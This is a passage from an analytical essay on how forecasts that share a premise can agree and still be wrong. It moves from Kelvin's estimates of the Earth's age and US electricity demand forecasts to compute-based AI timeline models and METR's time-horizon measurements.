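Thomson's estimate of the Sun's age, by contrast, did fail because of a source of energy unknown at the time, the fusion of hydrogen into helium. So his two best-known results were wrong for unrelated reasons, though their agreement had strengthened his confidence in both. Stevenson calls it a misfortune that they came out so similar.

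### Why did separate errors give similar ages?

Even if the estimates failed separately, their agreement near 100 million years is less of a coincidence than it seems, partly because they were vague. Thomson's range of 20 to 400 million years covers a factor of 20. Suppose a worthless method could give any answer between one million and ten billion years, with each factor of ten equally likely. Its answer would fall inside Thomson's range about a third of the time.

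In the 1890s, before Joly published, Thomson cut his estimate to between 20 and 25 million years. Joly's 89 million is therefore close to a figure, 98 million, that Thomson had already abandoned.

Nor did the geologists work in ignorance of the physics. In 1867 the geologist Andrew Ramsay told Thomson that he could well believe in ten billion years of geological history. By the end of the century, after decades of argument with Thomson, geologists had accepted that the Earth had a finite age which they ought to calculate. It would be surprising if the physicists' figure had no influence on which rates of deposition seemed reasonable. (England and colleagues, in American Scientist's *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (2007), point out that the geologists' own estimates were just as wrong as Thomson's and often more so.)

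The errors also all made the estimated age too low. Apart from the tidal argument, each method divided a quantity by a rate and left something out. Thomson missed most of the heat available to the Earth and nearly all the energy of the Sun. The sediment method missed rock that had worn away, and Joly missed the salt that leaves the sea. Five methods can therefore have different faults and still be biased in the same direction, if each includes only what its author knows about.

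### American electricity demand

The electricity forecasts are a much clearer case of a shared premise. From 1946 to 1972, American electricity sales grew by 7.1% a year, enough to double them every ten years. *Commission Treatment of Overcapacity in the Electric Power Industry* (Kaufman, Kelly and Hemphill, 1984) explains that prices fell for most of this period because the industry's costs were falling, and that most people who studied the industry expected these trends to continue. Companies planned construction 10 to 15 years ahead on that basis.

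Oil prices then rose sharply in 1973. Electricity cost 24% more in 1974 than the year before, and sales fell for the first time since the Second World War. From 1973 to 1982, sales grew by only 2.1% a year. Over ten years, growth of 7.1% a year would multiply demand by 1.99, while 2.1% multiplies it by 1.23. A company that built for 7.1% growth and got 2.1% would have about 60% more capacity than it needed.

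The companies cancelled many power stations, which reduced the surplus, but it was still large. The usual target was 20% more capacity than the year's peak demand. In 1982 the national figure reached 57%, or 39% excluding plant that was unavailable at the peak. Kaufman and colleagues expected most regions to still have too much capacity in 1992.

Forecasters were slow to accept that growth had changed. The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), an industry body, published the companies' combined forecasts each year. A chart from the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, a US government research centre, gives the growth they expected over the following ten years:

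| Year of forecast | Expected growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1977 | 5.7% |
| 1978 | 5.2% |
| 1979 | 4.7% |
| 1980 | 4.0% |
| 1981 | 3.4% |
| 1982 | 3.0% |
| 1985 | 2.2% |

In 1977, four years after the break, the companies still expected growth more than two and a half times as fast as the average for 1973 to 1982. They then lowered their forecast by roughly half a percentage point each year. On one graph, the successive forecasts spread out below one another like the ribs of a fan, so economists call the pattern the NERC fan. Nelson, Peck and Uhler (1989) note in *The NERC Fan in Retrospect and Lessons for the Future* that NERC's projections had been too high and had come down every year since 1974.

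Part of the delay may have been reasonable, because a forecaster cannot tell a lasting change from a temporary one after one bad year. National Economic Research Associates' *NERC summary load forecasts* suggests that the forecasters did not foresee the economic slowdown and either expected high electricity prices to be temporary or underestimated how strongly customers would respond to them.

Some analysts treated agreement as a reason to trust a forecast. Lane (1977), in *Consensus Forecast of U.S. Electricity Supply and Demand to the Year 2000*, compared published projections of electricity's share of all energy use and found "close agreement". Lane applied an average that seemed to represent the consensus to a forecast of total energy use, and arrived at 6,200 billion kilowatt-hours in the year 2000, over three times what utilities generated in 1975. By 1992 NERC expected only about 3,500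 billion for 2000. Projections for nuclear power differed by a factor of about thirty, which showed how uncertain they were, and Lane decided that a consensus would be meaningless.

Having many forecasters did not help much, because a nationwide rise in prices affected every company. Each company knew about its own region, and mistakes about a new factory in one place would tend to cancel mistakes about housing in another, which could make the national total look reliable.

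There had been warning signs. In the mid-1950s electricity use grew about three times as fast as the economy, but by 1969–73 it grew only twice as fast. Costs began to rise in the early 1970s, partly because of pollution controls and partly because larger power stations no longer seemed to bring savings. Sales were still following the trend, so someone would have had to ask why they were growing to see that one of the reasons was disappearing.

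The forecasters later made a milder version of the same mistake in the opposite direction. Hudson (1993), in *Analysis of Recent Projections of Electric Power Demand*, found that from 1987 demand ran slightly above the forecasts in most years, and that the companies responded with small, cautious increases. Hudson also noted that NERC gave an 80% chance that peak demand would grow 0.7% to 2.9% a year. NERC's forecast from a decade earlier, 4.0%, was well above that range.

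### The stall in clock speeds

A trend can also break without invalidating the forecasts that seem to depend on it. A processor's clock speed, the number of basic cycles it completes each second, rose quickly for decades and was an obvious reason computers improved. Desktop processors passed three billion cycles a second in the early 2000s, but then clock speeds almost stopped rising because faster chips produced more heat than manufacturers could remove cheaply.

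Computing kept improving in other ways. Manufacturers put several processors on one chip, made each do more work per cycle, and built specialised chips that carry out thousands of calculations at once. Four processors at three billion cycles a second can in principle do as much as one at twelve billion, if the work divides into four parts. Graphics chips, which later became the main hardware for training AI, suit work that divides into many parts.

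A forecast of clock speed made in 2000 by extending the trend would have been badly wrong by 2010. A forecast of total computing power could have been about right, even if its author had expected faster clocks to provide it. But a forecast of how fast a program would run would have been too high if the program had to perform its steps one after another, because extra processors do little for such a program. So when one input stalls, a forecaster has to know whether something else can replace it for the particular result being forecast.

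### Perrin and Avogadro's number

Agreement between methods has also settled scientific questions correctly. Philosophers' favourite example is Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance, such as 32 grams of oxygen. The French physicist Jean Perrin measured it in several ways from 1908, when some scientists still doubted that molecules existed.

One of Perrin's methods used tiny grains of resin suspended in water. Gravity pulls the grains down while water molecules knock them about, so they thin out with height much as the air does. Let *w* be the weight of a grain in water and *h* the rise over which the number of grains halves. Avogadro's number is then:

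*N* = *RT* ln 2 / (*wh*)

Here *R* is the gas constant, which chemists already knew, and *T* is the temperature above absolute zero. If a grain weighs 8.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ newtons in water, and the number of grains halves every 0.03 millimetres at 20 °C, the result is 6.9 × 10²³.

Perrin also measured how far single grains wandered in a given time. He compared his values for Avogadro's number with those from quite different phenomena, including the scattering of sunlight by the air and the helium that radium gives off. Nearly all the values lay between 6 and 7.5 × 10²³, and the modern one is 6.02 × 10²³.

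The two methods that used resin grains shared some premises. Both needed the size of the grains, for example, so an error there would have affected both. But a mistake about resin could not affect the amount of helium that radium produces. The estimates also agreed much more closely than those for the age of the Earth. A worthless method that could give any value across four orders of magnitude would come within a factor of 1.25 of Perrin's value only about one time in twenty, but would fall within Thomson's range about one time in three.

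All the methods assumed that matter consists of molecules, which was the claim Perrin wanted to test. Without molecules, there would be no reason for the resin grains and the radium to give the same number, so the match was evidence for the assumption. By contrast, two timelines that both assume continued scaling can give the same date whether or not scaling continues, just as the electricity companies' forecasts matched one another whether or not the 7% growth was going to last.

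### How to diagnose a shared premise

Perry's way of criticising Thomson is probably the best one to copy. Perry changed one assumption, about how heat moves inside the Earth, kept the rest and recalculated. The possible age rose from about a hundred million years to a couple of billion, so Thomson's answer depended on that assumption. Thomson had also assumed there was no radioactive heat, but adding it to his calculation barely changes the age, so that mistake was not what mattered. A list of Thomson's assumptions would include both without showing which one affected the answer.

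A forecaster can test whether several methods share a premise by making the same change in all of them. Lower growth in demand would have reduced every electricity company's forecast. In contrast, no single correction fixes the estimates of the Earth's age, because adding fusion changes the estimate of the Sun's age but not Joly's estimate from salt. For AI timelines, a forecaster can slow the growth of compute in each method, see which dates change, and then do the same for algorithmic progress. This will be easy for a compute-based model but harder for a survey, which has no calculation to repeat.

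The premise also has to be specific. When clock speeds stalled, it was still true that computers would keep improving, but no longer true that clock speeds would keep rising. "Scaling" has to be specified too, because it covers four separate conditions.

Testing only the premises that already look doubtful would also be a mistake. Thomson allowed that the Sun might have an unknown source of energy, and in 1862 he called chemical heating of the whole Earth extremely improbable but not impossible. He was much surer that the Earth was rigid. He inferred from the tides that at least the outer 1,500 kilometres were as stiff as steel, which is true over the hours that a tide takes. Perry replied that rock might still flow over a billion years, as cobbler's wax does over months. Thomson used the wax's slow flow in a favourite demonstration, but he did not see that the Earth might behave the same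 way.

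## How compute-based models depend on scaling

Compute-based timelines are the easiest AI forecasts to test with Perry's method because each contains an explicit projection of how fast effective compute will grow.

### The crossing date

A compute-based model combines a probability distribution for the effective compute that the target AI requires with a projection of how much effective compute developers will have each year. The model's arrival date is when the projected compute reaches the requirement.

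If growth is steady, the calculation is short. Let *G* be the gap between present effective compute and the requirement, in orders of magnitude. Suppose that training compute multiplies by *c* each year and that better algorithms multiply its value by *a*. Then:

years to arrival = *G* / (log₁₀ *c* + log₁₀ *a*)

The AI accountant example assumed a gap of three orders of magnitude, with fourfold growth a year in compute and threefold growth a year from algorithms, which gives 2.8 years. Fourfold growth is realistic, since Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* puts growth for the largest models at 4.2-fold a year since about 2018. The table shows how slower growth changes this forecast.

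| Compute growth per year | Algorithmic progress per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Years to arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3× | 1.08 | 2.8 |
| 2× | 3× | 0.78 | 3.9 |
| 2× | 1.7× | 0.54 | 5.6 |

In the last row, algorithmic progress is also half as fast on a logarithmic scale, falling from a factor of three to its square root, about 1.7. With both parts of the growth at half speed, the wait doubles.

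Whether 3.9 or 5.6 years is the better answer to a slowdown in compute depends on what drives algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues use a standard equation from the economics of ideas, in which *A* is the gain from better algorithms and *E* is research compute:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

Here λ measures how much extra research compute helps, and β measures how quickly good ideas become harder to find. In the long run, *A* grows at λ/β times the growth rate of *E*, so halving the growth of research compute eventually halves the rate of algorithmic progress. Because the slowdown takes time, the answer on their assumptions would lie between the last two rows. If researchers' labour also matters and keeps growing, the answer would be closer to 3.9.

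The timing of a slowdown also matters. If growth continues at the original rate for two years and only then falls to the rate in the last row, the AI arrives after 3.6 years, because most of the required growth happens before the slowdown.

Real models use a range of compute requirements, and slower growth delays the later dates in that range most. Suppose the forecaster's 10th percentile for the gap is one order of magnitude, the median is three and the 90th percentile is five. At the first row's growth rate, AI arrives in 0.9, 2.8 and 4.6 years respectively. At the last row's rate, it arrives in 1.9, 5.6 and 9.3 years. The early date moves by about a year and the late one by more than four, so the growth path matters less to someone who mainly cares whether AI could arrive very soon.

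### Biological anchors

Forecasters have made calculations like this for decades, usually by comparing computers with the human brain. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. The most influential modern version is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, the source of the brain-based estimate in Karnofsky's table. It forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

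Nobody knew how much compute such an AI would need, so Cotra used several biological quantities as anchors. Some combined the computing power of the brain with different assumptions about how far ahead the AI would have to plan, from seconds to years. Another was all the computation that animals' nervous systems had performed during evolution. Cotra weighted the anchors to get a probability distribution for the compute needed, then estimated when somebody could afford it. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), a podcast interview, Cotra described that date as a "proxy" for when the AI would arrive, which might be earlier or later.

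The result was roughly a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) raised the probability for 2036 to 35% and moved the median to about 2040. The reasons included unexpectedly fast progress, a lower bar for what counts as transformative, and the possibility that training on short tasks would be enough.

Most forecasters now expect even earlier dates. The original report's main error was underestimating how fast effective compute would grow. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) compares the report's assumptions with later measurements. Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how quickly computing would get cheaper. But the report assumed algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, and the measured rate was about 200%. Overall, effective compute grew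 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold.

Alexander puts the compute gap at about twelve orders of magnitude. Closing it would take 22 years if compute grew steadily at 3.6-fold a year, and 12 years at 10.7-fold. By comparison, an error of one order of magnitude in the compute requirement moves the date by less than two years at the slower rate. Growth in Cotra's report was not steady, so these figures only show the size of the effect. John Crox, who reviewed Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to the report, found that using the measured growth rates moved its date from 2043 to 2030.

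Cotra based the estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image recognition. By 2019, researchers could match the accuracy of a well-known 2012 system with 44 times less training compute, so the compute needed had halved about every 16 months. Cotra suspected that progress towards transformative AI would be slower than progress on such a narrow test, and so assumed a halving about every two and a half years. Cotra acknowledged having "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends". Progress at the frontier turned out to be faster than on the old test, where researchers had already made the easy improvements.

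The anchors affected the forecast less, though people argued about them far more. According to Astral Codex Ten, the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and using only the most plausible one, which is based on a brain that plans over hours to days, barely changes the forecast.

The blogger Nostalgebraist had objected at the time that the whole model amounted to assuming that Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, would continue. Alexander replies that every forecast has background assumptions, including that no meteor hits the Earth. That is a fair defence of making the calculation, but the meteor is a poor comparison. A meteor strike is very unlikely and nobody needs to estimate a rate for it, whereas the growth of effective compute is a number in the model, and an error in that number threw the forecast off by more than a decade. Nostalgebraist's main worry,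 chip improvement, was the wrong part of that growth, though he also pointed out how little research supported the figure for algorithms.

The report also understated its uncertainty. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that it used single values for algorithmic progress and the falling price of compute, where it should have used distributions. As a result, it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the present median, even though its distribution for the compute requirement was wide.

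### The Direct Approach

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* (2023) uses a scaling law, rather than the brain, to estimate how much compute it would take to train a model whose writing an expert could not tell from another expert's. Epoch AI chose scientific papers as the test, reasoning that an AI able to produce convincing research could probably do real research.

The scaling law predicts a language model's average error in predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Some of that error is unavoidable because text is unpredictable. The rest adds a little evidence with each token that a model wrote the text, so an ideal judge who reads enough will eventually identify it. A better model has less avoidable error, so the judge needs to read more of its text to be sure. Epoch guessed that the text would need to reach between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens, and that human judges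 need about 53 times as many tokens as an ideal one.

The requirement depends heavily on these guesses. With Epoch's central values for the scaling law, avoidable error falls so slowly that a model needs about three million times as much compute to stay convincing for ten times as long. Epoch called the figure of 53 perhaps the most subjective in the model and put it between about 10 and 290. Moving across that range alone changes the requirement by more than nine orders of magnitude. Epoch also thought the method gave an upper limit, since there may be easier ways to automate research than imitating people's writing. It therefore moved all the requirements closer to 10²⁵ operations, about the size of the largest training run at the time, so 10³² became 10³⁰.

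This model therefore depends on continued scaling in two ways. As in Cotra's model, growth in compute and better algorithms determine when the compute requirement is met. The estimate of that requirement also assumes that the scaling law holds many orders of magnitude beyond the models on which researchers measured it.

Epoch assumed that algorithms would improve about 2.5-fold a year. It put spending on the largest training run at $61 million in 2023 and assumed this would grow by 146% to 246% a year, or roughly threefold. But it capped spending at a share of world output, probably between 0.0137% and 1.46%, or about $16 billion to $1.7 trillion at 2023 levels. If spending triples every year, it reaches $16 billion around 2028 and $1.7 trillion around 2032. Epoch also capped the gains from algorithms and specialised chips.

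These limits explain the unusual shape of the forecast. The median was 2029, with a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030. The probability rose by only 28 percentage points over the next twenty years and by only six over the fifty years after that. If the compute requirement is low enough, developers reach it while spending is still growing quickly. Otherwise, they may have to wait decades for economic growth and cheaper chips to make enough compute affordable. The early dates therefore depend heavily on rapid spending growth, but the full forecast already includes many futures in which that growth ends.

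Epoch said the model's output was not its overall view of when transformative AI would arrive, and it revised the model several times. The model had assumed that spending would grow by 34% to 91% a year. In October 2023, Epoch switched to the trend for all significant training runs, not only the very largest, which raised the assumed growth from roughly 1.6-fold to threefold a year. More recently, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors will probably expand in stages, checking the returns from each stage before paying for the next, and that larger projects take longer to build.

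### The AI Futures Model

Newer models calculate some of the growth that Cotra and Epoch had assumed. In *GATE* (2025), also from Epoch AI, investment increases effective compute, AI automates more work, and the larger economy can fund more investment. The AI Futures Project, the group behind Lifland and colleagues' forecasts, focuses instead on AI that speeds up AI research. It released its AI Futures Model in December 2025 with the post *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* and revised the model in August 2026.

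The model starts from projections of the leading company's compute and human workforce. It divides the compute in fixed proportions between training, experiments and running AI coders. Research progress depends on how much coding the company can do, how much compute it has for experiments, and its research taste, or skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. This progress makes software more efficient, and the model multiplies that efficiency by training compute to get effective compute.

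As effective compute rises, AI can do more of the coding. The company then runs experiments and finds better methods sooner, which raises effective compute faster. Several assumptions slow this feedback loop. New ideas become harder to find. A hundredfold increase in parallel coding labour counts as only about a tenfold increase, and a tenfold increase in compute for experiments counts as about 4.5-fold. Faster coding is also of limited use when a company is waiting for chips. In December 2025, Lifland's central settings had AI speeding up software research by only about 10%.

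In the model, compute growth slows as companies run into limits on chips, energy and investment, and workforce growth slows too. The group's earlier *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025 with the AI 2027 scenario about superintelligence, was more optimistic. It projected that the leading company's compute would grow 3.4-fold a year until December 2027. That figure combined 2.25-fold yearly growth in the world's stock of AI compute with a 1.5-fold yearly rise in the company's share.

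The change from the earlier model to the AI Futures Model shows how much the path matters. With Lifland's central estimates, the date for a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder, moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About four of those five years came from changes to the path: about two from expecting a smaller speed-up from AI before that milestone, about one from slower growth in compute and labour, and about one from treating compute for experiments as a separate input. The remaining year or so came from other estimates, mostly about how time horizons grow. The group said that improvements to its modelling had changed its views more than the new evidence had.

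Slowing growth also gives the distribution a long tail of late dates. In August 2026, Halstead's 10th percentile for the Automated Coder was January 2027, the median was January 2029, and the 90th percentile was January 2050. The AI Futures Project told a reader on its blog that it projects compute and labour to grow more slowly further into the future, which spreads the later dates over more years. These forecasts therefore allow for a gradual slowdown, but if growth slows earlier or more sharply than projected, the medians will be too early.

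The model assumes that improvements in data keep pace with improvements in algorithms, rather than treating data separately. Lifland thinks that running short of good data could delay progress. He has lengthened his personal forecasts partly for this reason, but he made that adjustment by judgement, outside the model.

### The dispute over curve shapes

In the original AI Futures Model, the forecaster chose the time horizon that an Automated Coder would need and estimated how much effective compute it would take to get there. The estimate depends on whether each doubling of the horizon takes as much effective compute as the last. Growth is exponential if it does, and faster than exponential, or "superexponential", if each doubling takes less.

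Let *d* be the ratio of the effective compute needed for one doubling of the horizon to that needed for the previous doubling, with both measured in orders of magnitude. Lifland's median for *d* was 0.92. Suppose the present horizon is one hour and the next doubling takes 0.3 orders of magnitude. Ten doublings would raise the horizon to about six working months, and eighteen would raise it to about 125 working years, the horizon Lifland thought an Automated Coder might need.

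| Required horizon | Doublings | Orders of magnitude if *d* = 1 | Orders of magnitude if *d* = 0.92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 10 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| 125 years | 18 | 5.4 | 2.9 |
| Infinite | No limit | No limit | 3.75 |

The choice between a horizon of six months and one of 125 years matters a great deal if growth is exponential, but hardly matters if it is superexponential, because the later doublings then take so little effective compute. Even an infinite horizon takes less effective compute on the superexponential curve than a 125-year horizon does on the exponential one. In December 2025, switching to an exponential curve while keeping Kokotajlo's other settings moved his date for the Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034.

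The fullest criticism is *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal. It concerned the group's earlier model, in which the horizon's first doubling took 4.5 months and each later one took 10% less time. Infinitely many doublings would then take 4.5/0.1, or 45, months, so the horizon would become infinite after 45 months from any starting value, even a nanosecond instead of 15 minutes. Titotal also fitted two superexponential curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers. They matched the past about equally well, but by 2030 one predicted an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

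AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepted some of this. It acknowledged a programming error that had made the median about nine months too early, and said the group's case for the curve had been underdeveloped. But it defended superexponential growth, arguing that an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has, by definition, an infinite horizon, which an exponential curve never reaches. It also argued that long tasks mostly need the same general skills, such as planning and correcting mistakes, so an AI that has learned to manage a one-year project has learned most of what a two-year project needs. To the point about a nanosecond starting horizon, it replied that a forecaster who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, since an AI that far behind would still be on the slower part of the curve.

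That last reply is convincing, but the first implies only that growth must become superexponential at some point before AI surpasses people at every length of task, which may be too late to affect the Automated Coder. A physicist commenting on the group's blog argued that an AI could be superhuman with a horizon of ten years or much less, and that its horizon could then keep growing exponentially, as chess programs kept improving long after they had beaten every human player. Kokotajlo called it reasonable to combine an exponential curve with a lower required horizon, and the model allows this. Lifland also tested the curve against his own intuitions about how hard longer tasks are. These implied a *d* of about 0.93 for shorter tasks and 0.7 for longer ones, so no single value fitted, but he found no better curve that was as simple.

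The two fitted curves show that past data cannot yet settle the dispute, which is about how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. The two sides could agree on how fast companies will acquire compute and still make forecasts five years apart.

### Three anchors and one path

In August 2026, partly because of this problem, Lifland and colleagues added two other ways to estimate the requirement. The one they prefer uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so they extrapolate the amount above 1.

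A simple version uses Kokotajlo's central estimates, which were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for the amount above 1, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The amount above 1 must then rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counted from August 2026, the resulting date is May 2028.

The present uplift is uncertain. METR measured an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which it thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4, which was probably an overestimate. With the other two numbers unchanged, a present uplift of 1.2 would move the date to about May 2029, and an uplift of 4 would move it to September 2027. This twenty-month difference is modest compared with the five years at stake in the dispute over time horizons.

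The other new anchor is the leading AI company's revenue. Revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In the model, each order of magnitude of effective compute adds a fixed number of points to that index, so the model can convert revenue into effective compute. Each forecaster then guesses what the company's revenue would be when it first has an Automated Coder. This is hard to judge, and revenue also depends on things other than AI capability, such as how much compute the company uses to serve customers.

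Kokotajlo got similar dates from all three anchors and wrote that they had given "basically the same answer, independently". He had chosen the numbers before seeing the results, and the similar dates made him slightly more confident in the forecast. That is partly justified, because time horizons, uplift and revenue come from different data, and each could easily have implied a very different requirement. But the anchors were not fully independent. One person had chosen all three thresholds for the Automated Coder, and Lifland had looked at the results of the simple uplift model before setting his own uplift numbers.

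But the anchors share the path, and a simplified calculation shows why their agreement contains no information about it. Suppose that an anchor would reach its threshold in *T* months if its present trend continued, and that effective compute is now growing by *g* orders of magnitude a month. The anchor then implies that an Automated Coder needs *gT* more orders of magnitude. To turn this back into a date, the model divides by future growth, *f*:

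months to arrival = *T* × *g* / *f*

If growth stays the same, *g* and *f* cancel out and the date is simply the one from the anchor's own trend. If growth changes, every date changes in the same proportion. Take three invented anchors that give 20, 22 and 24 months:

| Growth of effective compute | Anchor 1 | Anchor 2 | Anchor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As at present | 20 months | 22 months | 24 months |
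| Half as fast | 40 months | 44 months | 48 months |
| Twice as fast | 10 months | 11 months | 12 months |

The three anchors match equally well in every row, so a forecaster could not tell from the match alone which row was right. In the real model, the paths can differ somewhat between anchors, because the choice of anchor affects how quickly AI takes over coding and so how much it speeds up research. But all the paths use the same projections of compute and human labour.

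The simple uplift calculation has no term for compute, but it still assumes continued scaling. The five-month doubling time comes from a period when compute and algorithms were improving rapidly, and extending it to 2028 assumes that whatever produced it will continue.

Kokotajlo's fourth comparison used the group's estimate that events were unfolding at about 75% of the speed in the AI 2027 scenario. At that pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. At 60%, it would arrive in early 2028. This comparison does not use the AI Futures Model's path, so its agreement with the others is a slightly better test. But it assumes that events will keep the same pace relative to the scenario, and AI 2027 projected rapid growth in compute until the end of 2027.

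Evidence about the path has to come from other sources, such as companies' spending plans and chip orders. Halstead noted in the August update that the model's input projections were rough and that nobody had updated them since December. By then he had come to expect more investment in AI than the projections included. If he was right, the dates from all three anchors were too late, however closely they agreed.

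## How benchmark and time-horizon extrapolations depend on scaling

Perry's test is harder to apply to a chart of time horizons. In a compute-based model, a forecaster can slow the growth of compute by changing one number. A time-horizon chart plots only the length of tasks each AI model can complete against the model's release date, so a forecaster can extend the line to 2029 without estimating chips, spending or algorithms. The same is true of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) plotted against time.

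Leaving out the causes of a trend can be an advantage. The trend in AI ability could continue through a slowdown in compute if algorithms improved fast enough to compensate, much as total computing power kept rising after clock speeds stalled. Whether it would continue depends on what has been driving it, which the chart doesn't show.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR pays people to attempt most of its tasks and measures a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. These people have about five years' relevant experience on average but have never seen the task, so their times are closer to a new hire's than to those of someone who knows the project. An AI model with tools for running code then attempts each task six times.

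METR next fits a logistic curve, which falls from near-certain success on short tasks towards certain failure on long ones. If *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, the curve says that for a task of length *t*:

odds of success = (*h*/*t*)^*k*

Here *k* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If a model has a 50% horizon of four hours and *k* is 1, its odds of success on a one-hour task are 4 to 1, so its 80% horizon is one hour. If *k* is 0.5, its 80% horizon is only 15 minutes.

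The 50% and 80% horizons come from the same curve, so they are not separate measurements. One of the original paper's main authors at METR points out that a model can end up with a lower 80% horizon after improving on hard tasks, because the improvement makes the whole curve shallower. METR (2026) found that other reasonable curves would lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

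The last step is to plot the 50% horizons of record-setting models on a logarithmic scale against their release dates, so that steady doubling appears as a straight line. In METR's March 2025 paper, the horizon doubled about every seven months.

### The faster trend since 2024

In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, a larger suite of 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks to the original 170, dropped 15 and revised 53, then retested 14 models. The long-run doubling time did not change, but the recent one became shorter:

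| Models included | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

(The long-run figure for the new suite relies on old measurements of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR did not retest.)

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, had a horizon of about five minutes on the new tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. That is six doublings in eighteen months, or one every three months. When METR published another update in November 2026, Newsroom America described the earlier chart as showing a doubling every four months, which is close to the figure for models since 2023.

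Some of the change comes from the choice of tasks. The new suite lowered the estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. This made the recent trend steeper, although the models themselves had not changed.

Measuring difficulty by task length may also exaggerate the speed-up. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that every doubling of task length adds the same difficulty. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. More than two of the six doublings between GPT-4o and Opus 4.5 fall within that 2-to-30-minute range.

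But the speed-up is probably not just a result of measuring tasks by human completion time, because the ECI does not use those times and also began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, as *METR Time Horizons* notes. The long-run doubling time is also more robust than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for failed human attempts and for uncertainty in the human times. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. METR may also have given harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that ErnestScribbler could not rule out and that might matter more.

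### Where the tasks run out

None of the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 takes a person more than 30 hours. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. In February 2026, METR (2026) described even the new suite as nearly saturated. Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Since May 2026, METR has warned that it cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with this suite.

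A forecast of a one-month horizon, or 167 working hours, therefore extends the trend to tasks more than five times as long as any in the suite. METR's November update added much longer tasks, but its title describes AI abilities as "getting harder to measure", which suggests that the problem remains.

The tasks also cover a limited range of work. When METR applied the method to other fields, horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but those for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. METR also found that models did much worse when people judged their work as a whole than when a program scored it.

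Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the trend with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI on their own internal work. At 80% success, the horizons implied by ECI scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If the gap stayed constant, real work would lag the benchmark by a fixed delay. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so the delay would be 15 months if horizons double every 89 days and 22 months if they double every 131. But Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October, which would mean that the delay is growing. Every benchmark extrapolation that forecasts more than test results depends on measured ability continuing to carry over to real work. Naam's comparison is evidence against that condition, although it covers only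 four months of growth and relies on horizons converted from ECI scores instead of measured directly.

### Putting compute back into the trend

Whitfill and colleagues supply what the chart leaves out, an equation that connects time horizons with compute. They assume that the time horizon *Y* depends only on effective compute, which is training compute *C* multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, *A*:

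*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

They do not assume any particular shape for *F*. If γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%, then:

growth of *Y* = γ × (growth of *C* + growth of *A*)

These are logarithmic growth rates, so fourfold growth a year at half speed is twofold, not 2.5-fold.

The next step uses the equation for algorithmic progress given earlier, in which better algorithms come from research compute, *E*. In the long run, *A* grows at λ/β times the rate of *E*. If companies also keep training and research compute in a fixed proportion, both grow at the same rate as their total, which Whitfill and colleagues call R&D compute. The result is:

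growth of *Y* = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute

Whitfill and colleagues then observe that both time horizons and R&D compute grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. If the equation is right, γ must have been constant too. If γ also stays constant in future, halving the growth rate of compute will halve the growth rate of the horizon.

They estimate γ at 0.454, so ten times as much effective compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long, and doubling the horizon takes 4.6 times as much. They also estimate that algorithms improved 3.5-fold a year. The table combines these figures with Epoch AI's estimate that training compute grows 4.2-fold a year.

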